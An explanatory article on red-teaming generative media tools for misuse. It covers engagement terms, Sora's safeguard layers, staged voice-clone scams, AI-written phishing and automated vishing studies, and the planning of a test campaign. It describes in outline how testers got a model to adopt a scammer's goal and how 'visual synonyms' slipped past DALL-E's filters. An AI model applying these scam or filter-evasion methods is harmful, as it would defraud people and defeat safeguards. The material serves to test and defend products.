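# How Ethical Hackers Test Generative AI Products for Misuse Before Release

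## What ethical hackers do and how generative media tools are abused

Ethical hackers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses and report them. For most of the trade's history, the system was a computer network, and the worry was that a criminal would break into it. Developers of generative media tools, which produce images, audio or video from a written prompt or an uploaded sample, now bring in people with similar skills to test how their products could be misused. A scammer can misuse such a product without breaking in, by opening an account and using it as its makers built it. The testers try to find out, before release, how much harm he could do that way.

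*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In February 2024, OpenAI showed the first clips from Sora, a model that turns text into realistic video, but did not release the model to the public. The following week, the ethical hacker Rachel Tobac explained such testing in a Science Friday radio interview, *OpenAI’s New Product Makes Incredibly Realistic Fake Videos* (2024). Tobac runs SocialProof Security and specialises in deceiving people, with permission. She had already cloned a voice on television to trick an employee. She said that in red teaming, a group of experts "act as adversaries" to learn how malicious people will try to manipulate a tool.

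Tobac was glad that OpenAI was doing this with Sora, but she thought it would miss something because the deception takes place on social media, after the video leaves the product. For instance, someone could make a clip of long queues at a polling station without breaking any of OpenAI's rules, then use it to keep voters at home.

OpenAI released Sora in December 2024 and Sora 2 in September 2025. In March 2026 it announced that it would close the app, the website and the developer interface to use its staff and scarce computing power elsewhere, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A footnote on the page for OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* states that the product was no longer available from 26 April 2026. Sora is still a useful case because OpenAI published so much about how it tested and guarded it, and other companies still offer tools of this kind. Runway's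 *Product Updates & Changelog* (2026), the update log of a company that sells many such models through one service, lists three new image models from other firms within four days of November 2026.

### Permission, scope and report

Ethical hackers use the same tools and tricks as criminals but differ in the terms they work under. IBM's *What is ethical hacking?* gives the usual terms. The company under attack gives permission and agrees with the hackers on the dates, methods and systems to test. The hackers do no damage, keep no stolen data, and report what they find only to the company. Well-meaning hackers who work without permission, or who publish a flaw while the vendor is still fixing it, are called grey-hat hackers, and their work can alert criminals to a weakness.

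The agreement is normally in writing. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, describes what it should contain. The agreement states who may test, which systems they may test, which are off limits (a payroll database, say), and what happens if the testers find a real intruder. A related document, the rules of engagement, authorises acts that the organisation's own policies would otherwise forbid. If another company owns part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too.

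These terms make sense when the client is also the likely victim. A bank that pays for an attack on its own network learns where it is vulnerable, so it has good reason to keep the report private. With a voice-cloning product, the person who could lose money is not the client and usually isn't a customer either.

### Four kinds of test

People use several names for this work almost interchangeably, and the differences matter for reading the results.

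NIST's glossary entry *penetration testing* roughly defines a penetration test as an attempt to defeat the security features of a particular system under agreed constraints. The test runs through planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Automatic scanners can list possible weaknesses, but a penetration tester proves they are real by exploiting them, often several in combination.

A red-team exercise has a wider target. NIST defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. If the goal is to get a fraudulent payment approved, the team may attack the software, enter the building or trick an accounts clerk, depending on what a real attacker would do.

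AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" and broadened its meaning. A 2023 US executive order, which Ahmad and colleagues quote, defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including harmful outputs and the risk of misuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses a similar working definition, but warns that the field has not agreed on scope, structure or criteria and that some of the activity may be for show. At its core, AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find out how someone could make a system cause harm.

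A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report a flaw that falls within a published scope. OpenAI (2026) opened one in March for abuse and safety risks, alongside its older bounty for security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible problem submitted with suggested remedies. The listed categories include AI agents that act on a user's behalf, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions, but not deceptive video. The program excludes jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's restrictions, although OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms and may reward reports of other flaws that lead directly to user harm, case by case.

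A benchmark evaluation is a fixed set of test cases, usually run and graded by a program, that yields a score. Microsoft's AI red team insists that this is a separate activity from red teaming. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a benchmark measures harms somebody has already defined, whereas a red team looks for undefined harms that a new capability may have created. Each activity can still inform the other. Anthropic, another large AI developer, has called red teaming a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative evaluation, a description quoted in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026). Programs that generate attacks by the thousand have since made the two even harder to distinguish. As a rule of thumb, a percentage in a company's account of its "red teaming" comes from a benchmark, perhaps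 one based on what human red teamers found.

### From breaking in to misusing what works

Misuse testing checks whether someone can use a properly working system to harm a third party, whereas security testing checks whether someone can break into it. Microsoft's team started in 2018 with conventional security flaws and ways of fooling classifiers, and in 2021 it was still mostly testing application security. After that, a growing share of its operations probed for harmful content, though the security work continued. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products.

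Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every operation with the same template, a form of threat model (a statement of who might misuse a product, for what goal, by what means and against whom). It lists the system, the actor whom the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness that lets those techniques succeed, and the impact. The template covers both an intruder who steals a customer database and a fraudster who wants a convincing voice. They advise testers to decide first which real-world harm to worry about, then work back to the routes that lead there. OpenAI's testers start from a similar question, which Ahmad and colleagues phrase as "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

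Conventional red teams mainly consider economic or reputational harm to the organisation they test (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, 2025), but AI systems can also harm other people and society. One risk manager interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described the job as testing in advance so that the AI does not output harmful content. Success is harder to recognise in this work than in penetration testing. A penetration tester who obtains the secret file has succeeded, but a misuse tester who produces a video clip must still judge whether it would fool, for example, a finance clerk.

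AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a small code change often fixes a vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues note that many of the best-known weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Developers therefore combine imperfect defences to try to make attacks harder.

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that one profession should test both AI and conventional software. Attackers exploit the weakest link, whichever kind it is, and AI red teams could use the rules of engagement and disclosure practices that security professionals spent decades developing. In a literature review they cite, none of the 69 papers on conventional red teams had the team exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a stage of agreeing terms before the engagement. Others argue that AI differs in kind and needs its own reporting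 centres and bounties. The case for merging looks strong on procedure, but it is incomplete for generative media, because the weakest link in a voice scam is often the person who answers the phone rather than the software or the model.

Specialists in social engineering can help here. Social engineering means getting access, money or information by deceiving people instead of breaking software. Security testers have long used it to check whether staff follow procedure. According to a table of skills in NIST's guide, penetration testers need extensive knowledge of networks and operating systems, while social engineers need the "ability to influence and persuade people" and to stay composed under pressure. Someone with that background is likely to know how good a fake has to be, which may not be very good if the caller sounds like the boss and is in a hurry.

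In a Microsoft case study, testers examined whether a language model could run scams. After getting the model to accept a scammer's objective, they connected it to readily available text-to-speech and speech-to-text programs so that a target could talk with it. The case study reports no trial on unsuspecting people, so this proof of concept shows that such a system can be built but not how often it would work. A test limited to the model's written answers would have missed its potential use in spoken scams.

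### Scams, impersonation and disinformation, step by step

The three main abuses are scams, impersonation and invented personas. Marchal and Xu (2024) note in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* that all three predate the technology, but that easy access to it may change the costs and bring in people who lacked the technical skill. Laying out each abuse as a chain of five steps makes it easier to see which steps a test of the product can reach.

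| Step | Scam | Impersonation | Disinformation | Inside the product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Someone who can send money or reveal a password | A person whose face or voice is worth borrowing or attacking | A group of voters, patients or bank customers | No |
| Gather material | Recordings and photos of someone the target trusts | Recordings and photos of the person | A current event or fear to attach the item to | Only the upload |
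| Generate | A cloned voice or a fake video caller | A deepfake: synthetic media of a real person doing or saying what they did not | A realistic scene, with or without real people | Yes |
| Deliver | Phone call, video meeting, advertisement | Post, message, advertisement | Post with a caption that misdescribes it | Only if the product has its own feed |
| Profit | A transfer, or access to an account | Money, humiliation, a damaged reputation | A changed opinion, a lower turnout, a panic | No |

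The columns overlap. Impersonation is often a means to one of the other two, and the scam that Marchal and Xu retell belongs in two columns. In early 2024 an employee of an international company joined an online meeting with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of them computer-generated, and transferred about HK$200 million (some US$26 million). The scammers used a media tool only to create the fake colleagues. They found an employee with authority to pay, set up the meeting and moved the money away by other means.

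The material needed to impersonate someone is now easy to gather. Tobac said in 2024 that cloning a voice took her less than 30 seconds. ElevenLabs offers a video model, *Creatify Aurora 2.0*, that needs only a single photo and an audio clip to produce a talking, gesturing figure, according to its product page. Most people with a social media account have published that much. A developer can't keep those photos from being public, but it can inspect them when someone uploads them, and a tester can check whether that inspection works.

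Disinformation is hard to test for because the lie may lie entirely in how people caption and share an item. OpenAI gives the example of a protest scene, which is legitimate in a film but becomes disinformation when somebody posts it as news. A tester working inside the product can establish that the tool will generate the scene, but has to assume or simulate what happens afterwards.

Abusers usually deliver the media through a platform that the tool's maker doesn't run, and that platform may have its own checks. YouTube has a likeness-detection tool that finds videos using a creator's face, and it will extend the tool to phones and later to voices, according to *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026). Sora was unusual in having a social feed, so OpenAI could control part of the delivery step. *Launching Sora responsibly* explains that OpenAI scanned everything in the feed against its policies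 and added human review for the most serious harms.

### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

Generative media products use layers of safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent misuse. Developers describe these layers in system cards, which are published accounts of a product's risks, tests and protections. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) is unusually detailed, and most of the layers it describes also appear in later products.

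The earliest layer of protection is applied before the model is trained. OpenAI filtered the most explicit and violent material and some hate symbols out of Sora's training data, reasoning that a model has more trouble producing content that was absent from its training. This helps with pornography and gore but does little about fraud, because fraudulent videos draw on ordinary footage, such as a person talking in an office.

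Next, the prompt filter checks the request and any uploaded file with a classifier, a model that sorts prompts or outputs into allowed and disallowed. Sora used a general moderation classifier, lists of blocked words, and a customised version of GPT for subtler problems such as deceptive content. The customised model checked text and uploads together, because a photo and a sentence that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Video generation is slow, so these checks could run while the user was already waiting.

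A request that passes may still be changed before it reaches the video model. Sora used a language model to rewrite prompts, partly to improve the footage and partly for policy reasons. It removed the names of public figures, described people by specific attributes, and referred to branded objects in generic terms. Unlike a refusal, this gives a user who named a public figure a video, but of someone else.

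Output classifiers examine generated media before the user sees it. For the first Sora, OpenAI sampled two frames per second when checking for child safety and one per second when checking for deceptive election content. Sora 2 added sound, so OpenAI extended the scan to transcripts of the audio (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025). Transcripts capture the words but omit the voice, which matters most in an impersonation.

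For all these classifiers, a stricter threshold raises the block rate, which is the share of policy-violating cases that the safeguards stop (engineers call it recall). It also raises the number of false blocks, which are legitimate requests stopped by mistake. OpenAI chose stricter thresholds for nudity when the user had uploaded an image than when there was only text.

Likeness and consent checks concern whose face is being used, and they run partly at upload, before anything is generated. In the 2024 interview, Tobac wondered whether OpenAI's ban on celebrity likenesses, which presumably covered Joe Biden, also covered TikTok stars. Any list of protected people will leave someone out. With Sora 2, OpenAI set out to block all real people except users who had opted in through its cameo feature, and it did not support text prompts for videos of public figures. An opt-in rule doesn't require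 a list of famous people, but the system must still detect that a face belongs to a real person.

Provenance marks record where an item came from for anyone who checks later, but they don't prevent misuse. C2PA, named after the industry coalition that maintains it, is a standard for cryptographically signed metadata attached to a file, which lets software detect tampering with the record of how someone made and edited the item. A screenshot doesn't preserve that metadata. A visible watermark survives a screenshot, but people can crop it out, and Tobac doubted that viewers would notice the small grey lines that turned into OpenAI's logo in the early Sora clips. After artists complained that the visible mark got in the way of their work, OpenAI let paying users download videos without it but kept the metadata. For Sora 2, OpenAI made the watermark move around the frame.

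An invisible watermark is a pattern in the image that software can detect but people can't see. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the company's newest image product combines C2PA with one such watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID. Viewers still can't conclude that an unmarked video is real, because many tools add no mark.

The last layer is account monitoring. OpenAI took reports from Sora's users, used automation and human review to look for patterns of use, removed videos and penalised offenders, who could reply. Filters check one request at a time, but a reviewer with the account history can notice that someone has made forty versions of the same stranger's face. Testing before release covers this layer least. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that even a late pre-release version with its filters switched on may lack the enforcement, detection and response that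 the public product will have.

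## Staged attacks and experiments on people

Finding out whether people would believe what a product generates requires trying to deceive someone. Ethical hackers, journalists and security companies stage demonstrations, often with one target or none. Researchers run experiments on dozens or hundreds of people and count how many are deceived.

### Demonstrations

Tobac cloned a voice on television for the CBS programme 60 Minutes, which had hired her to show how easily a scammer could use information found online. According to the transcript, CBS News' *How con artists use AI, apps, social engineering to target parents, grandparents* (2023), the programme asked her to target a colleague, Elizabeth, who knew nothing about it.

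Tobac found Elizabeth's mobile number on a business networking website. She used an app to clone the correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi's voice from television clips, which took about five minutes. While the crew set up for an interview, she called Elizabeth, using a second tool to make the caller ID display "Sharyn". Speaking through the cloned voice, Tobac said that a trip to Ukraine was on and asked for Alfonsi's passport number. Elizabeth read it out. Tobac then played the recording back and explained the trick.

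The attack shows that a cloned voice can fool someone who works with the real speaker, and that making one takes minutes. Tobac (2023) said the whole hack took five minutes. But viewers saw only one call, and a single success is compatible with almost any success rate. Tobac said on the programme that people fall for this type of attack "every single time", without saying how many times she had tried it. Elizabeth also saw a fake caller name on her screen. Tobac herself pointed to that name as a reason to trust the call, so an ordinary voice on a bad line might have got the number too.

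Recorded Future's *Adversarial Intelligence* (2024) describes how researchers at the company, which tracks hackers and other threats, faked a conference call in which four of its executives promoted a fictional sponsorship deal. They trained an open-source voice tool on public interviews and recordings of internal calls, then laid the new audio over existing footage. Less than a minute of sound is enough to train such a tool. Many commercial voice-cloning services require proof that the speaker has agreed, but a scammer could avoid that check by using a tool like this one, which did not require it.

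The researchers also reported that someone had to find and clean the audio clips by hand, and that the open-source software had a delay of about half a second, which would have made a live call awkward. The delay has since become less of an obstacle. Fraunhofer's *A real time warning system for fake videoconferences*, from August 2026, describes software that falsifies voices and faces as people talk. An outsider would have had the interviews as training material, but probably not the internal calls. Recorded Future reports no attempt to fool an employee with the finished video.

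In a separate test, the same team cloned news websites and filled them with AI-written propaganda. It estimated that each article cost less than one cent, compared with about a dollar for a writer who earns $10 a day and produces ten articles. From this, it concluded that disinformation could become a hundred times cheaper. However, only 30% of the automated attempts to clone a site worked without human help, and the estimate leaves out the wages of whoever fixes the rest.

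The security company Sophos tested how much of a whole scam campaign it could automate. *The Dark Side of AI* describes how Sophos' AI team first asked a language model to build a fraudulent online shop from scratch. The model could produce the parts, but a person still had to combine them. The team then prepared a template with fake login and payment pages, and had a set of AI agents fill it with products, pictures, audio from the supposed owner and matching advertisements. Using this template, the system could generate hundreds of different shops. Sophos concluded that would-be scammers would still need some expertise, but less than one would hope. A skilled person could do the hard part once and share it with others. Sophos gives no figures on whether shoppers would have trusted the sites.

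### Uplift

Uplift is how much more harm people can do with a new tool than they could with what was already available. It matters to developers because a product that can be used for fraud may add little harm if fraud was already easy.

Telephone fraud was possible before voice cloning. In 2019 a CNN technology reporter asked Tobac to steal his data. O'Gara (2019) reports that Tobac needed two of his Instagram posts, and that CNN attributed such attacks to a good phone persona and a few basic tools. The 60 Minutes programme also featured a woman who lost $9,000 in 2020 to a caller posing as her grandson. When she told him he didn't sound like himself, he said he had a cold.

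Cloning may still help attackers, despite these cases. It might work on people who would hang up on a stranger with a cold, or let a clumsy liar do what previously took Tobac's talent. To find out, a researcher would have to call many similar employees with the same story and the same falsified caller ID, using a cloned voice for a random half and an ordinary voice for the rest. The difference in how many complied would be the uplift from the voice. Most demonstrations test only the new tool, often on just one person, with no comparison group.

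Success rate is also only part of the sum. Suppose a scammer has *B* hours, each attempt takes *t* hours, a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim *L*. The expected harm is then

(*B* / *t*) × *p* × *L*.

A tool can raise the total by making attempts faster, more convincing or more lucrative, or by bringing in more scammers. Tobac's demonstration gives a rough value of *t* with the tool but no value of *p*, and it gives neither value for a scammer without the tool.

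On Science Friday, the interviewer asked Tobac the uplift question of what an attacker could do with Sora that older technology didn't allow. She said Photoshop had long fooled people, but they trust video more because they assume it is hard to fake. She thought the public would often need about three years to catch up with a new technique. If she is right, realistic video raises *p*, but part of the increase is temporary.

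### Phishing emails

The experiments that come closest to measuring uplift are on phishing, which means sending written messages that trick people into revealing information or opening a harmful link. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through universities and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

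| Group | Email | Clicked the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One existing spam message, toned down to get past filters | 12% |
| Human experts | One message offering research work to students in any field | 54% |
| AI | A different message for each person | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | A different message for each person, checked by a researcher | 56% |

For the AI groups, a program searched the web for each person's work and interests, and it found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. A language model then wrote each person an email tailored to that information.

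The AI emails had no advantage in clicks over the experts' emails. According to the abstract, they did 350% better than the control group, but that comparison favors the AI because the control email was poor bait. It asked for $320 for a workshop, whereas the experts offered students a research position. The workshop may also have been over by the time the invitation arrived, since it started on 1 February 2024 and the experts' email gave an application deadline in November 2024.

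Each group had only about 25 people, so the true gap between AI and experts could easily be 20 percentage points in either direction. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a formatting error extended the link through the rest of the message. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference could be chance, but the error may have affected clicks more than whether AI or an expert wrote the email.

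AI more clearly saves time. When the researchers worked by hand on four targets, finding the information and writing a tailored email took about 34 minutes per target. When AI did the work and a human corrected it, the average was under three minutes. Full automation took no human time and cost about four cents per email. In a 40-hour week, someone working by hand could reach about 70 people, and someone correcting an AI's work could reach about 900. If a little over half of those people clicked, the person working by hand would get roughly 40 clicks and the person using AI roughly 500.

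The experts in the experiment didn't tailor their emails to individuals, though. They wrote one message for their whole group, and it did as well as the AI's emails. When the targets resemble each other, as students do, the 34-minute figure greatly overstates the time AI saves. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse with a larger and more mixed audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable is even less certain, because they had no data on how many clicks lead to a payment and borrowed conversion rates from legitimate marketing.

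Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* describes a similar test of older people that Heiding worked on with journalists in 2025. The reporters used chatbots to write several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding sent a selection to 108 volunteers from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. About 11% clicked on a link. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who couldn't explain why he had responded to a discount offer he didn't need.

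*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) can't measure uplift, because none of its volunteers received an email written by a person. Reuters quotes a 5.8% success rate per email from the security firm Proofpoint, whose clients send simulated scams to their own employees. The older volunteers seem to have done nearly twice as badly, but their figure counts people rather than emails. Of the 268 emails they received, 12 worked, a rate of 4.5%, which is slightly below Proofpoint's. Retired volunteers and office workers differ in too many ways for either comparison to be conclusive.

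The number of clicks could be too high or too low. Reuters notes that choosing the most persuasive emails may have raised it. Heiding and Lermen suspect the opposite bias, because people who join a study on emails and then receive several odd ones within days may be more careful than usual.

### Live phone calls

In voice phishing, or "vishing", the caller has to answer the target's questions and doubts during the attack, whereas a phishing email is written in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that makes these calls without a human operator. Like Microsoft's scam test, it combines a language model with speech software, but this time people took the calls.

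The researchers recruited 240 people online to play employees with access to both sensitive and harmless information at an invented company. An AI caller got sensitive information from 52% of them. One group of participants received no warning about telephone scams, and three others received increasingly explicit warnings. In the group with no warning, 77% gave the information away, compared with 33% in the group with the strongest warning. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

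The comparison between groups is good evidence that warnings help but still leave many people vulnerable. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because no human callers tried the same script. The low cost suggests that any uplift would come from savings and scale, since a human scammer has to be paid and can hold only one conversation at a time.

The percentages probably don't carry over to real calls, and Figueiredo and colleagues warn against assuming they do. The participants were protecting a fictional employer's made-up data, and some may have cooperated because they thought the exercise required them to answer the caller. The system also used stock voices, so the experiment tested whether software can keep up a deceptive conversation, but not whether it can pass for someone the target knows.

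### Recognising a cloned voice

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service from ElevenLabs and played clips to 604 listeners in two studies.

In the first study, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. The researchers didn't tell them that some voices were artificial. When both clips were real and came from one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%.

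The last figure shows that listeners weren't just inclined to say "same". It also gives a rough baseline for uplift, since an impostor who happens to sound a bit like the boss would seldom pass this test, while a clone usually does. Still, matching a voice is different from getting money. The caller who blamed a cold in 2020 got $9,000 even though the voice didn't sound right to the victim.

In the second study, 300 other listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, where guessing would give 50%. They did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech, so Barrington and colleagues suggest keeping a suspicious caller talking and asking open-ended questions. They also point out that their listeners were concentrating on the voice. Someone who has just heard that a relative is in jail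 would be more distracted.

Other studies mostly agree that people are unreliable at telling artificial voices from human ones, although scores depend on the clips. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners consistently tended to label clones as human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged the opening seconds of scam calls and did worse than chance. That study used only eight clips per condition, and its artificial voices came from ordinary text-to-speech software rather than cloning.

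A larger 2026 study repeated a 2021 experiment, providing a check on Tobac's expectation that the public slowly catches up. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* reports that listeners correctly identified 71.2% of fake clips, about the same as before, but their accuracy on real clips fell to 64.1%. ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026), a blog post from a voice-security vendor, gives the earlier figures as 72.9% and 72.7%, and the new sample as 1,768 people who made 35,532 judgements.

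So people seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling fake voices from real ones. They may have learned something even though their scores held steady, because the fakes improved in the meantime and the researchers deliberately favoured difficult ones. But the growing distrust of real voices could lead someone to ignore a genuine call from their bank or dismiss an authentic recording of a politician.

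### Video

Video experiments have mostly tested whether viewers believe a clip, which is more relevant to disinformation than to fraud. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Designing safeguards against deepfake deception in the digital age* describes one in which students watched deepfake videos with varying labels and numbers of likes and comments. A clear on-screen statement that the video was a deepfake substantially reduced trust. More likes and comments made the information seem better but hardly affected trust. A small percentage of the students trusted the videos enough to comply with the requests in them.

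A warning label may lower trust in a deepfake without cancelling its effect. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, participants watched a video and judged whether a man was guilty of a crime. Deepfakes still influenced viewers who had received a warning. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on telling people a video is artificial, including the visible watermarks on Sora's clips.

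There is much less evidence on live video deception. One of the nearest equivalents comes from virtual reality, where people meet as digital figures called avatars. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* describes a session in which two speakers swapped avatars partway through, so that each avatar suddenly had the wrong voice and accent. A substantial proportion of those attending didn't notice. A fake video call depends on the same inattention. But nobody asked the audience for money or a password, and people may look more closely at a colleague who wants a large transfer.

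### Consent and debriefing

The most realistic experiment would be to run a real scam on people without their consent. University researchers normally need approval from an ethics board and informed consent from participants, so they have to make their experiments less realistic, and they do this in different ways.

Heiding and colleagues had participants agree to receive targeted marketing emails, but didn't tell them that the emails would imitate scams or that the researchers would record their clicks, because knowing this would have made them wary. Afterwards, participants received a full explanation, or debriefing, with advice on protecting themselves. In the study of older people, anyone who clicked went straight to a page that explained the test. This was considerate, but it ended the experiment at the click. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 people who clicked as "compromised", although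 none of them had entered a card number or sent any money, and some might have stopped before doing so.

Other researchers decide not to attack anyone. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) studied emails that a language model had personalised with details from social media. Sending them to their targets would have raised "substantial ethical concerns", so the researchers asked people to rate how suspicious the emails looked. One group saw three AI-written phishing emails and another saw three real ones, in each case mixed with two harmless messages. Ratings can show which emails look more convincing, but a person asked to inspect an email reads it differently from someone clearing an inbox.

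Debriefing is harder with deepfakes than with emails. In the John Carter experiments, the researchers told some participants that a real video was fake, and had to correct this at the end. But the experiments mainly found that a warning doesn't fully undo a video's influence. A debriefing may not either, which is a good reason to be careful about showing participants a deepfake of a real candidate before an election.

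The 60 Minutes attack avoided most of these compromises. Elizabeth gave a real passport number to someone she believed was her colleague, without knowing it was a test. This was possible because permission came from the people she worked for, not from her. She said afterwards that she had "failed", and Alfonsi had to reassure her.

Employers already test their staff this way on a large scale, as Proofpoint's millions of simulated emails show. They could do the same with telephone calls, comparing cloned voices with ordinary ones to measure uplift. They would need a manager willing to have their voice cloned, and they would need to take some care when telling employees that they had been fooled.

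## How a red-team test is run before release

Before releasing a product, developers usually ask testers to try to deceive people with it, then change the product based on what the testers were able to make. They rarely measure how many people it would deceive. Ahmad and colleagues call such a test a campaign if it covers a particular model, system or problem and has a defined scope. In an OpenAI campaign, staff choose the testers, decide which version of the product to give them, write instructions, and turn the results into evaluations. A threat model comes before these steps, and someone also has to judge each finding and make repairs.

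The following example shows how the steps fit together. The company and all its details and numbers are invented. It is about to release a voice-cloning product. A customer uploads a recording, ticks a box to say that the speaker has agreed, types some text, and receives an audio file of the text read in that voice. The company is worried about family-emergency scams, in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble and asks for money.

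### The threat model and the questions

Nobody can test everything that might go wrong with a product, so the company needs priorities. At OpenAI, internal teams set the initial ones because they have seen the early test results and know which abilities they expect to improve. They also consider where earlier products broke the rules and how people will probably use the new one. Outside testers then refine or expand the priorities.

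Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area of testing its own questions or starting hypotheses. Many of their sample questions are about where a model changes the risk by making something faster, cheaper, more accurate or less dependent on expertise. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) explicitly recommends measuring this effect, called uplift.

Microsoft's red team also considers what the system can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of attacks that hide instructions in an encoding. A small language model may not understand the encoding, so testing it for such attacks would probably waste time. Similarly, a voice product that can only read in a flat newsreader's tone needs less testing for whether it can fake a tearful phone call.

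The invented company writes down a threat model in which a scammer has no technical skill, a free account, and a short clip of someone's voice from social media. He wants that person's grandmother to send money before she has time to check. The company wants to know whether he can clone a voice without its owner's consent, whether the product will speak the words he needs, and whether the result is any better than he could get from a free tool.

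*MimicLM* (2026) presents a model that can imitate a speaker from only three seconds of audio, so the company keeps short clips in the test, despite one engineer's argument that they won't be enough. The company's ordinary quality checks wouldn't have covered this risk. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, finds that standard practice largely leaves out malicious uses.

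### Choosing the testers

OpenAI's criteria for its network of outside testers included expertise in a relevant field, no conflicts of interest, varied backgrounds and countries, and fluency in more than one language. OpenAI described technical ability as helpful but not required. The mix of expertise depends on the product. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and biased depictions was more relevant.

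Internal testers can start early, when the product barely works, and they can see things the company won't show outsiders for legal or commercial reasons. But they may share the designers' assumptions, and they have colleagues who want to release on time. In its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute therefore asks that whoever plans the attacks be independent of the manager responsible for developing the product. External testers are more independent and know things the company doesn't. Hiring them takes time and money that, as Ahmad and colleagues admit, smaller organisations may not have.

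A crowd can test more than either group. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) describes the Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which recruited diverse communities to find weaknesses in image generators. An interviewee in *Organization Matters* said that his company recruits particularly aggressive users and places them among its professional red teamers. This seems unusual, since the same study found that red teams generally have little contact with users. Crowds are probably best for testing products with their safeguards in place, because a company can't easily give thousands of strangers an unprotected voice cloner and keep it from leaking.

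Different specialists notice different problems. An ethical hacker looks for a way round the safeguards and tries combinations that the designers didn't consider. A fraud investigator knows what scammers say and when victims become suspicious. A disinformation scholar may know which rumours are circulating before a particular election and what kind of picture would seem to confirm them.

Testing a voice-cloning product depends more on a fraud investigator than on a scholar. The invented company hires a former bank fraud investigator, an ethical hacker who specialises in deceiving people by phone, and testers who speak Spanish and Hindi. Six employees agree in writing to lend their voices. On the first day, the investigator points out that a cloned voice doesn't have to mention money to be used in a scam. In many of the cases she worked on, the "grandson" spoke for only ten seconds, crying,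 and then handed the phone to a "lawyer" who made the rest of the call in his own voice.

Ahmad and colleagues note that thinking like an attacker and handling harmful material can psychologically harm testers, especially those from marginalised groups. They call for fair pay, informed consent and mental health support. They also acknowledge that outsiders with research or business interests may gain an unfair advantage from seeing a model early.

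### Four levels of access

The version of the product that testers receive determines what they can find. The table is based on the four levels that Ahmad and colleagues describe.

| Version | What a test can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | The model's early abilities, in time to influence its training and design | How the released product will behave, and perhaps some abilities, since a raw model is hard to use |
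| Before release, partial safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses, and what later training has added | Whether the filters and other defences around the model work |
| Before release, full safeguards | Whether someone can get past the model's refusals and the filters together | Often account enforcement, detection and response |
| Live product | How all the defences work together, including enforcement | What the model could do without them |

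The live product gives the most realistic test of the defences, but by then the public is using it. Findings from a very early version may be obsolete once the company retrains the model or adds a filter.

Testing a product both with and without its safeguards shows whether the safeguards are all that prevents a misuse. Suppose a company's voice-cloning product blocks every request for a tearful plea. This doesn't show whether the underlying model can generate convincing crying. The company then tests the version without safeguards and finds that ten seconds of source audio is enough to produce convincing sobs. It now knows that only the safeguards prevent this misuse, and it should take that into account if anyone later proposes relaxing them.

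Testers look for gaps that remain with the safeguards on. In tests of DALL-E, they found that sexually explicit requests got past the defences when they used what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, which are innocent terms for things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.

A tester with access to the developer interface can use a program to send requests, while one who uses the ordinary web page sees what a customer would see. OpenAI has also built special pages that show several outputs side by side.

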